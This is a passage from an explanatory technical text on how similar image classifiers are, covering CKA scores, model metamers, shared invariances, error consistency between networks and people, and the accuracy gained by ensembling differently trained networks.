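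$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, rotating the whole set of axes or multiplying all the activity by one constant leaves it unchanged.

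Kornblith and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten replicates of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one replicate, they used CKA to find the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one at the same position. It was 99.3% of the time. With mean canonical correlation, an older measure that gives equal weight to large and small patterns of activity, the figure was 1.4%.

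CKA also showed orderly relationships between networks with and without shortcuts, and between shallow and deep ones. The additional layers of a deeper network seemed to fit in between those of a shallower one. So architectures share a rough sequence of processing. But CKA could give this result even if it only tracked how far the processing had gone, and two networks could go through similar stages using different clues.

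### Why a score of 0.997 can hide a difference

Take four pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and two networks with two units each.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X, unit 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Network X, unit 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network Y, unit 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Network Y, unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only Network X can distinguish the cat from the dog, and only Network Y can distinguish the car from the truck. The product of the networks' first units is 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, and every other product between the networks is 0, so the numerator is 36² = 1,296. Within each network, the two units' products with themselves are 36 and 2, so the denominator is 36² + 2² = 1,300. The CKA is still 1,296 / 1,300, or about 0.997.

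The score is high because CKA weights each pattern by its share of the activity, and the difference between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the activity here. If the first units gave 1 and −1 instead of 3 and −3, the score would fall to 0.8, although each network could tell apart the same pictures as before.

The weighting can also make a score too low. Suppose two networks contain the same two uncorrelated patterns, but the first pattern is three times as strong as the second in one network and a third as strong in the other. Their CKA is 0.22, even though the next layer's weights could completely undo the difference. Kornblith and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that the strength of a pattern matters because training is sensitive to it and because the strongest patterns are the ones that recur across replicates.

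Near the output, scores can also be high because both networks sort the pictures into the same classes. If two networks classify every picture correctly and their last layers reduce each class to a single point, with all the points equally far apart, their CKA will be 1 whatever clues they used. Real networks seem to do this in part. Kornblith and colleagues found that two replicates shared only about ten dimensions in the 64-unit layer just before the class scores, matching the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

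### Pictures that match one network's inner response

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on internal features that is most similar to exchanging rebuilt pictures. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activity as a photograph at some stage of one network but can look completely different. The name comes from research on human perception, where two physically different lights can look the same colour.

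Feather and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise $\|A-A'\|/\|A\|$, where $A$ is the network's activity for the photograph and $A'$ its activity for the adjusted image, called a metamer. They left out the term that makes reconstructions look natural, because it would have hidden what they wanted to find. They kept a metamer only if its activity matched the photograph's much better than chance and the network put both images in the same category, out of 16 broad ones. Then they showed each network's metamers to all the other networks.

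Metamers from the early stages of most networks resembled the original photographs. A standard ResNet-50 put metamers from its own late stages in the right category, but other networks generally didn't recognise them, and people's accuracy on late-stage metamers was close to chance. ResNet-50's late layers therefore respond in almost the same way to a photograph of a dog and to something that looks like noise to a person.

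The texture bias of convolutional networks doesn't seem to be why people find their metamers hard to recognise. Feather and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise.

Changing the architecture did help. AlexNet's strides skip pixels between kernel positions without smoothing the picture first, so fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones. A modified AlexNet smooths before it skips, and other networks recognised metamers from its middle stages significantly better than those from the standard version. This supports the idea that a network's strides affect which patterns it tolerates, although the evidence comes from one modified network.

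When a second network fails on a metamer, it must be responding to something that the first ignores. That could be an object part missing from the metamer or noise that never occurs in photographs. The pictures rebuilt by tuned autoencoders have the same ambiguity, but it is worse for metamers because they start out as pure noise.

### Replicates don't ignore the same changes

The average over all those other networks mixes architectures with training methods, so it can't show how well a replicate would do. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, made the comparison with pairs of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. They took ordinary pictures $X$, built pictures $X'$ that produced nearly the same activity in the first network $m_1$, and measured how similar the second network's activity was on the two sets:

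$$\text{shared invariance} = \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big).$$

Ordinary CKA compares two networks' features on the same pictures. This measure instead compares one network's features across pictures that produce nearly the same features in the other. The table gives the results for the layer before the class scores. Adversarial training means training on pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

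| Pair of ResNet18s | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Same answer from both networks on $X'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard replicates | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52.1% and 34.7% |
| Two adversarially trained replicates | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89.1% and 90.1% |
| Standard network tested on pictures matched to the adversarially trained one | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |
| Adversarially trained network tested on pictures matched to the standard one | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |

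Two standard replicates look almost identical by ordinary CKA, yet they agree on only a third to a half of the pictures matched to one of them. So poor transfer of metamers between architectures isn't, by itself, evidence that the architectures differ. But Nanda and colleagues report that networks with shortcut connections tend to share more invariances with one another than networks without them do, which suggests that architecture also has some influence.

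The last two rows are as lopsided as some of the results with rebuilt pictures, even though both networks share an architecture and a training dataset. A lopsided result between a VGG and a ResNet could therefore come partly from how each was trained.

These figures come from pictures found by a search that ignored the second network. When Nanda and colleagues made the search also maximize the change in the second network's response, shared invariance fell below 0.1 for all the pairs, including the two adversarially trained replicates. Even networks that usually tolerate the same changes can respond very differently to pictures chosen to make them differ.

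### How much depends on the search?

If metamers are unrecognisable because each network has its own peculiarities, matching several networks at once should make them easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using the convolutional networks AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-B. They adjusted each picture to match one network for ten steps, then the next for ten, cycling through the networks for a total of 40,000 steps. Late-stage metamers made for a single network stayed unrecognisable, but those made for all four were recognisable.

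The convolutional networks seem to share something useful that the transformers lack, at least at the layers tested. Matching four networks constrains a picture more than matching one, which could bring it closer to the original, but the number of constraints can't be the whole explanation. Lukas and colleagues also matched four vision transformers, and those late-stage pictures were neither natural-looking nor recognisable.

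How often other networks recognise these pictures also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find pictures that preserve a network's response. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the pictures were further from the original photographs. A network ignores a huge variety of changes, and gradient descent from noise may find an unusually strange sample of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure isn't guaranteed to sample evenly.

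### Are networks converging on the same features?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and it covers networks with different architectures, training goals and even kinds of data. If it is right, classifiers should become more alike as they improve.

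Some units recur across very different networks, which is some evidence that the networks' features respond to the same things. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for such units using 1,600 pictures made by a generative network. It compared where in the pictures units were active, and counted two units in different networks as a match if each was among the other's five nearest neighbours. A Rosetta neuron is a unit in the generative network that has a match in every other network studied.

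If the distances between units were random, about 25 pairs would match between any two networks by chance, however many units they had. (With $N$ units in one and $M$ in the other, there are $NM$ pairs, and each matches with probability $5/N \times 5/M$.) Far fewer units would match in two other networks at once. With 5,000 units in the generative network, chance would produce about 0.1 such matches on average. Units that recur across several networks are therefore unlikely to be accidents, though two units can be nearest neighbours without being very similar.

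*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to larger models. It compares a transformer that generates pictures with one trained to match pictures to captions, and shows matched units at each of four sizes. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for shared concepts instead of shared units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary, and the universal version is meant to learn patterns that work across several vision models. It can in principle find a concept that one model stores in a single unit and another spreads over many.

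Finding that two networks share some features doesn't show how much of each network those features account for. The networks could share a hundred units and still rely mostly on thousands of others.

Layer-wide scores also support convergence in large networks, but only weakly if they aren't corrected for layer size. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA between replicates rose towards 1 as they widened the layers, but width can raise CKA by itself. If two layers of $p$ units each produce only unrelated noise on $n$ pictures, their linear CKA averages about $p/(n+p)$. With 10,000 pictures, that is 0.01 for 100 units and 0.5 for 10,000 units. The effect is usually weaker in real networks, because their activity is concentrated in far fewer patterns than there are units, and corrected versions of CKA exist.

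Even a properly corrected score would describe only the pictures used to compute it. The two standard ResNet18s had a CKA of 0.967 on ordinary pictures but still disagreed on about half or more of the pictures matched to one of them. Networks may well respond similarly to photographs and still differ on all other pictures. The similarity may matter more to someone combining classifiers to label ordinary photographs, but the remaining differences matter more to someone worried about deliberately altered pictures.

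### From similar features to the use of the input

The texture model T and the shape model S show how two features can get a perfect similarity score while responding to different properties of the input. Texture and shape indicated the same class in all 100 pictures. If T has a unit that outputs +1 or −1 according to texture, and S has one that does the same for shape, the two units have identical values on every picture. Their correlation and CKA are both 1, but removing the texture would disable only T's unit.

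Nanda and colleagues make a general version of this argument. A model is invariant to a change if its response stays the same when the input is changed in that way, and in general this can't be inferred from its responses to unaltered inputs. CKA can't separate clues that always occur together in unaltered photographs, however many are used, but it could if it were applied to pictures with one clue removed.

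Two networks can also share a feature but use it differently. Each might contain a unit that responds to bamboo, but one might give that unit a large weight for "giant panda" while the other gives it none. The units would match perfectly, yet the networks would still react differently to a panda in a car park. To measure how much each network uses the unit, one could set it to its average value and record how far the panda score falls. Repeating this test on pairs of replicates would show whether the weight given to bamboo depends on the architecture or only on the random start.

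## Do different classifiers make the same mistakes?

Comparing two networks' mistakes requires only a list of the test pictures each one got right. But two accurate classifiers will agree on most pictures by chance, so a raw count of agreements is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree. They call the result error consistency. Two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share of agreements is

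$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 1 if the classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two models each classify 750 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on a fraction 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of the pictures. If they actually agree on 850 pictures, κ is (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.6. Both are then right on 675 pictures and wrong on 175. When the first model makes a mistake, the second also makes one 70% of the time (175 out of 250), compared with 25% if their mistakes were unrelated.

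Real networks come close to these numbers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG, Inception and ResNet models, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Agreement averaged 0.85 over all 2,145 pairs, compared with the 0.62 expected if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

If two classifiers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.6 is what we would see if the second copied the first one's result, right or wrong, on 60% of the pictures and was independent on the rest. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ can be interpreted this way. In the example, the two classifiers would both be right or both be wrong on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.85 of the pictures.

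κ takes no account of which wrong answer a classifier gives. If one network calls a wolf a fox and another calls it a sofa, they count as agreeing.

### Unequal accuracies limit the score

AlexNet classifies 55% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, and Inception v3 classifies 77% correctly. Even if Inception v3 were right on every picture that AlexNet gets right, the two would disagree on the 22% that only Inception v3 gets right. Their agreement therefore can't exceed about 78%. Chance would produce 53% agreement, so κ can't exceed about 0.53. A low κ between a weak network and a strong one may therefore reflect only their difference in accuracy.

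### Sixteen networks and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 pretrained ImageNet networks: AlexNet, Inception v3, four VGGs, five ResNets, three DenseNets and two SqueezeNets. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as dog or chair. The experimenters combined the networks' 1,000 class probabilities into the same 16 categories. Ten people took part in each of the three experiments with altered pictures.

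| Test pictures | Number | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (one object's shape with another's texture; shape counts as correct) | 1,280 | 62–86% | 12–27% |
| Line drawings | 160 | 61–96% | 14–38% |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 64–85% | 24–56% |

In all three experiments, the networks were more consistent with one another than the people were. On the cue-conflict pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks use fairly similar strategies whatever their architecture, and that people use very different ones. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports an average κ between networks of 0.62, 0.48 or 0.67, depending on the set of pictures.

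The second conclusion may well be right, but these κ values are weak evidence for it. ResNet-50 was right on 18% of the cue-conflict pictures, and the ten people were right on 77.5% on average. With accuracies so far apart, κ could not have exceeded about 0.12 on average, even if each person had been right on every picture that ResNet-50 got right. The observed 0.068 is more than half of that. The difference in accuracy already shows that ResNet-50 doesn't rely on shape as people do, and κ adds little to that evidence.

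Geirhos and colleagues also used the line drawings to compare networks within and between families. Two networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, were more consistent on average than two from different families, such as a ResNet and a VGG, but κ was generally high in both cases. The highest value, 0.793, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families.

That record may be partly luck, since it is the highest of 120 pairs on a small set of pictures. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in κ by repeatedly sampling the test results at random, with replacement, and recalculating it. In simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures and accuracies of around 75%. When they reanalysed a later comparison of 52 models with people, people were still more consistent with one another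 than with any model. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be noise.

### A new architecture matters no more than a new random start

Each of the 16 networks was a single pretrained copy, so there were no replicates to give a baseline for their scores. Meding and colleagues provided one by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then training further networks, usually changing one thing at a time. They changed the random starting weights, the order of the training pictures or the learning rate in some networks, and replaced the architecture with a DenseNet-121 in another. The mildest variation allowed only small random differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

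κ with the original ResNet-18 was about 0.7 in every case. The networks' accuracies were all between 65.9% and 71.5%, so unequal accuracy can't have hidden much. By this measure, a DenseNet's mistakes on ordinary photographs are no more different from a ResNet's than a second ResNet's are.

At these accuracies, a κ of 0.7 means that two networks disagree on about 13% of the pictures. One network changes about as much during its own training. From one pass through the training pictures to the next, an average of 12.4% of the original ResNet-18's results flipped between right and wrong. (The average includes the early passes, when a network is still changing fast.)

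### Trivial and impossible pictures

Meding and colleagues then compared 13 of these networks. They call the pictures that all 13 got right "trivial" (48.2% of the validation pictures) and those that all 13 got wrong "impossible" (14.3%). If the pictures were equally difficult and the networks' mistakes were unrelated, all 13 would be right on only 0.8% of the pictures (0.69¹³ ≈ 0.008) and wrong on practically none.

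They found much the same with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a model trained to match pictures to captions, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, and BagNet-33, which classifies by small local patches. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the pictures, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible pictures, κ fell sharply, often to nearly zero. They conclude that architecture and training do affect a network's decisions, and that the many trivial and impossible pictures hide this effect.

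Much of this fall follows arithmetically from removing the other pictures, though. If two networks disagree on 13% of all pictures, all of those disagreements are among the 37.5% that remain, so the networks disagree on about a third of the remaining pictures. This lowers κ from 0.7 to about 0.3. For a pair that starts at 0.6, κ falls below 0.1.

The selection also depends on the answers of the networks being compared. With only two networks of equal accuracy, removing every picture on which they agree would leave only disagreements, and κ would be −1 whatever they had learned. The bias is smaller with 13 networks, but it doesn't vanish. A fairer test would use one group of networks to select the pictures and calculate κ for another. It would also have to include replicates.

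### What makes a picture impossible?

People can often recognise the impossible pictures. Meding and colleagues showed pairs of pictures, one trivial and one impossible, to nine people and asked which picture would be easier for a network. The participants chose correctly 81.4% of the time.

In a second experiment, eight people described 300 pictures. Networks averaged 64% accuracy on pictures with a clear main category and 37% on the rest. They averaged 61% on objects shown normally and 34% on objects shown very oddly. Wrong labels, which affect around 6% of the validation pictures, accounted for only a small part of the impossible pictures.

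Incomplete labels may matter more than wrong ones. ImageNet has one label per picture, but roughly a fifth of the pictures show several things. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A network that answers "barn" is marked wrong. They built a program that sorts mistakes by type and applied it to 962 models. Missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's apparent mistakes.

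Many of the remaining mistakes confused very similar classes, such as cornet and French horn. These confusions accounted for up to 88% of the remaining mistakes on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects. Other mistakes happened because a model responded to something that often appears with a class, such as answering "ski" for a picture with a ski mask and mountains but no skis. These mistakes give the most direct hint of what information a model uses, but they accounted for at most about 15% of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects.

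Across architectures, a model's accuracy strongly predicted its mix of mistakes. Peychev and colleagues found only slight differences between strong convolutional networks and strong transformers. But they compared the kinds of mistakes models made, not whether models failed on the same pictures. Two models could each make half of their mistakes by confusing similar dog breeds, yet misclassify entirely different pictures of dogs.

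Classifiers also make the same mistakes on medical pictures. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), every model tested misclassified the same 823 magnified photographs of skin, when only zero to three would be expected by chance. That estimate assumes that a model is equally likely to misclassify any picture, so the result mainly shows that some pictures are much harder than others. It doesn't show whether they are hard in themselves or because of something the models share, such as their training data.

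### Classifiers whose mistakes are more like people's

Some models fail differently from ordinary classifiers. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used three text-to-image models as classifiers. With Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a test picture and had the model remove it once for each class, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". They then chose the class whose result was closest to the test picture. Parti instead directly calculates how probable the picture is under each description.

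They tested these classifiers on 17 sets of altered pictures that people had also classified. In the table, shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape in a cue-conflict picture, out of all answers that match either its shape or its texture. CLIP was trained to match pictures to captions, and ViT-22B is a very large vision transformer.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
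|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

On the cue-conflict pictures, the three generative classifiers' mistakes resembled people's, while the ordinary classifiers' mistakes resembled one another. We would expect this from the generative classifiers' shape bias. People answer by shape 96% of the time on average, and the shape counts as correct, so any classifier that goes by shape will be right on mostly the same pictures as people.

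Over all 17 sets, the grouping is much less clear. Imagen has the highest κ with people, but Stable Diffusion only equals ViT-22B, and CLIP is ahead of both. Klein and colleagues found wide intervals on the same benchmark, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 may mean nothing. The models also differ in size, training data and resolution, as Jaini and colleagues acknowledge, so generative training isn't the only possible reason for Imagen's lead.

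Adding noise in training and testing raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%, but its κ with people fell slightly. Its accuracy also fell, which may have limited κ. Still, a strong shape bias evidently isn't enough to make a network fail on the same pictures as people.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), a newer study that compares people and models at increasing levels of distortion, still finds that people were more consistent with one another than with almost all of the models.

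### How networks can use different information and still fail together

The overlap in mistakes can be consistent with the results from masks and matched pictures. Two replicates of a ResNet18 can barely use each other's best pixels, yet replicates have a κ of about 0.7. This is possible because κ on ordinary photographs depends heavily on how many of the pictures are very easy or very hard.

Suppose we test the texture model T and the shape model S again, on a more varied set of 1,000 pictures. In 600 of them, texture and shape both clearly indicate the right class. In another 150, the object is tiny, half hidden, mislabelled or one of several, and neither texture nor shape indicates the labelled class. In the remaining 250, texture and shape each indicate the right class half the time, independently of each other.

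T and S each get 725 pictures right. They agree on all of the first 750, because either clue is enough for 600 of them and neither clue works for the other 150. They also agree by chance on half of the last 250, which brings the total to 875. The expected agreement is 0.601, so κ is (0.875 − 0.601)/(1 − 0.601) = 0.69. This is about what Meding and colleagues measured between real networks, even though T and S have no input signal in common.

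We can't tell from a κ of 0.7 between a VGG and a ResNet whether they use the same information. Geirhos and colleagues point out more generally that similar mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for two classifiers to share a strategy.

Cue-conflict pictures separate the clues, so a network's answer shows which one it followed. On these pictures, S would nearly always be right and T nearly always wrong. All 16 networks scored between 12% and 27%, and when ResNet-50's answer matched either clue, it matched the texture about four times in five. These results are better evidence of shared information than any κ on ordinary photographs.

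Even so, it shows only that the networks share a broad bias toward texture. If two of them classify a dog covered in a clock's texture as a clock, one may be responding to the numerals and the other to the hands.

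## What is gained by combining classifiers that use different information?

An ensemble can correct a member's mistake only if other members do better on that picture. Using different information therefore helps only if it makes the members misclassify different pictures. The texture model T and the shape model S share no input signal, but combining them would have corrected nothing on the first 100 pictures because both were wrong on the same five pictures.

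### When a vote or an average helps

Suppose three classifiers are each right on 80% of the pictures, and the ensemble gives the answer that at least two of them share. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the pictures and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the ensemble is right on 89.6%. If all three fail on the same pictures, the ensemble is right on 80%, the same as each classifier alone.

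Differences between the classifiers' mistakes can also make the vote worse. The three classifiers make 60 mistakes between them on every 100 pictures. If no two mistakes fall on the same picture, the vote is always right. If the mistakes always come in pairs, two wrong members outvote the right one on 30 pictures, and the ensemble scores 70%. Any two members would then differ on 20% of the pictures, with one right and the other wrong, but three identical copies would score 80%.

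In *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019), a committee that included VGG-16 (67% accurate on its own), ResNet-50 (67%) and Inception v3 (73.5%) scored 80.5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. With VGG-19 added, it scored 75.5%, perhaps because the two VGGs tended to misclassify the same pictures. But the drop may amount to only ten pictures, because all the accuracies on ordinary pictures are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200.

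Ensembles of neural networks usually average their members' probabilities instead of counting votes. For squared error, the effect of averaging is exact. If $y$ is the target, $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are the members' outputs and $\bar f$ is their mean, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

An ensemble's squared error is its members' average squared error minus the spread of their outputs. If the target is 1 and two members output 0.6 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The outputs average 0.75 and each lies 0.15 from that, so the spread is 0.15² = 0.0225. The ensemble's error is therefore 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, which is better than the members' average but much worse than the second member alone.

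Classifiers normally train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, split this loss in the same way, into the average member's loss minus the Jensen gap, which measures how much the members differ. If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, their average loss is 0.308, the gap is 0.020 and the ensemble's loss is 0.288. The gap is never negative, so averaging the probabilities never gives a higher loss than the average member's, though it can give lower accuracy.

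### What a different architecture adds

Two equally accurate classifiers can add very different amounts to an ensemble, depending on which pictures they get wrong. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied 82 models and paired most of them with the same ResNet-50. It measured error inconsistency, the share of pictures that exactly one of two classifiers gets right. Unlike error consistency, this measure isn't corrected for chance agreement, but chance agreement hardly varied in the main comparison, which included only models with accuracies between about 74% and 78%.

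The table shows some of the partners, with all figures in per cent. SimCLR is a ResNet trained first without labels, to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, and then with labels. ALIGN and CLIP learned to match pictures to captions, using large collections outside ImageNet. "Zero-shot" means the model chose among the class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Partner for the ResNet-50 | Main difference | Partner alone | Error inconsistency | Pair |
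|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ResNet-50 | random start | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | architecture | 75.6 | 10.8 | 77.7 |
| VGG19 | architecture | 74.2 | 12.3 | 77.5 |
| Inception v3 | architecture | 77.4 | 12.7 | 79.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | architecture | 74.6 | 14.7 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR | training method | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| CLIP-S | method and data | 75.7 | 16.9 | 80.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | method and data | 76.6 | 21.4 | 83.2 |
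| ALIGN, zero-shot | method and data | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 |

The original ResNet-50 scored 76.2% or 76.5% (the paper gives both), so combining it with a replicate added about one point and combining it with ALIGN added about seven. Pairs that differed only in training settings, such as the learning rate, had inconsistencies between 8.5% and 11.3%, and none scored above 77.5%.

For the 17 partners with other architectures, error inconsistency averages 11.7% and the pair's accuracy averages 78.6%. The partners' own accuracies average 76.5%, close to the replicate's 76.2%. So changing the architecture raises the pair's accuracy by about 1.3 points more than adding a replicate does. This probably overstates the effect of architecture because, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note, a new architecture may come with new training settings.

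These figures correspond to an error consistency (κ) of about 0.77 between the two ResNet-50s and 0.71 between the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121. Meding and colleagues found about 0.7 for both kinds of pair when they changed one thing at a time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had only one replicate, so the small gap between 0.77 and 0.71 doesn't contradict that result. The κ with ALIGN is only 0.37, too low for any plausible variation between training runs to explain.

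Training on the same pictures with a new method, as with SimCLR, added no more than a typical new architecture did. The large gains came from models that had also learned from other data. ALIGN may therefore help because its training data included things that ImageNet's training pictures don't contain, which isn't the same as using different information from the same pictures. But more data alone wasn't enough. A small vision transformer trained on the much larger full ImageNet collection, still with class labels, had an inconsistency of only 12.5%.

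### Confidence decides which model prevails

If two classifiers are both right about an image, averaging their probabilities also gives the right answer. When only one is right, the result depends on how confident each is. Suppose there are two classes, and the right model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 while the wrong one gives it 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the pair is right. If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2 instead, the average would be 0.4 and the pair would be wrong.

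When two models disagree, one that is overconfident on every picture would determine the combined prediction too often. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore used temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant before softmax so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. After scaling, giving both models equal weight was the best choice or close to it.

The table lets us estimate how often an ensemble is right when only one of its two models is. Two ResNet-50s are each 76.2% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 8.5% of the pictures, so both must be right on about 72%. Their ensemble is 77.3% accurate, which means it also gets about 60% of the disputed pictures right. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both right on only about 64% of the pictures, but exactly one is right on 23%, and their ensemble gets about 80% of those right. Adding ALIGN therefore gives the ensemble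 more mistakes to correct, and the ensemble corrects a larger share of them.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues traced this to confidence. When only one of two ResNet-50s was right, it was usually no more confident than the other. When only one of CLIP-S and a ResNet-50 was right, it was much more confident than the other. CLIP-S tended to do better on human-made things, and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural things. An EfficientNet, which is also convolutional, differed from the ResNet-50 in which pictures it was confident about, but these differences did not correspond to particular classes.

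The average of two classifiers' predictions can be right even when both classifiers are wrong, if each ranks the correct class second behind a different wrong answer. This happened for 94 pictures with a pair of replicates and for 355 with a pair trained on different data.

Adding a weak classifier can improve accuracy if its confidence reliably indicates when it is right. Combining the ResNet-50 with a zero-shot CLIP-S that was only 63.3% accurate still raised accuracy to about 78%. However, averaging a strong model with a weaker one can reduce the strong model's accuracy. A large vision transformer scored 88.3% alone and 87.5% when averaged with the ResNet-50.

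Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested whether the models had learned different features as well as different levels of confidence. They took a random half of the last-layer features from each of two models and trained a linear classifier on the combination. It did better than one trained on all the features of either model. They then picked features in an order meant to reduce overlap and counted how many it took to reach 76% accuracy. Pairs of replicates needed 2,304 features on average, pairs with different architectures needed 1,392, and pairs trained on different data needed 512.

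This is more direct evidence of different information than a difference in mistakes would be. But it shows what a linear classifier can extract from the features, and neither original network necessarily used all of that information.

### Forcing networks to disagree

If useful disagreement is so valuable, one might train the members to disagree. Abe and colleagues tried this on 574 ensembles, using four measures of disagreement. One version minimised

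$$\ell(\bar f,y)+(1+\gamma)J,$$

where $\ell(\bar f,y)$ is the ensemble's loss and $J$ is the Jensen gap. At $\gamma=0$, the two terms add up to the average member's loss, which is ordinary training. A negative $\gamma$ reduces the penalty for disagreement, and a positive one increases it.

Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet. For larger networks, including ResNet18, VGG11 and DenseNets, it harmed 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, three ResNet18s trained in the ordinary way had a combined accuracy of 71.49%. Encouraging disagreement lowered this to 71.10% at $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.16% at $\gamma=-0.9$. Penalising disagreement slightly, at $\gamma=0.1$, gave 71.37%.

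Large networks already classify most pictures correctly and confidently, and disagreement on those pictures can only make the ensemble worse. If four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's loss is 0.010. If training lowers one member's probability to 0.60, the average falls to 0.89 and the loss rises to 0.114. A method could avoid this by creating disagreement only on pictures the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but it would have to identify those pictures in advance. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions where disagreement increased the most would have been right without the increase.

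Small networks give more wrong or uncertain answers that disagreement could improve. Abe and colleagues also found that large networks that predict a number instead of a class could benefit from forced disagreement. This fits the explanation, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

These results don't conflict with the gain from ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues paired models that were already about equally accurate, so the models disagreed more without being less accurate. Forcing models to disagree usually lowers their individual accuracy.

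### Two networks or one better one?

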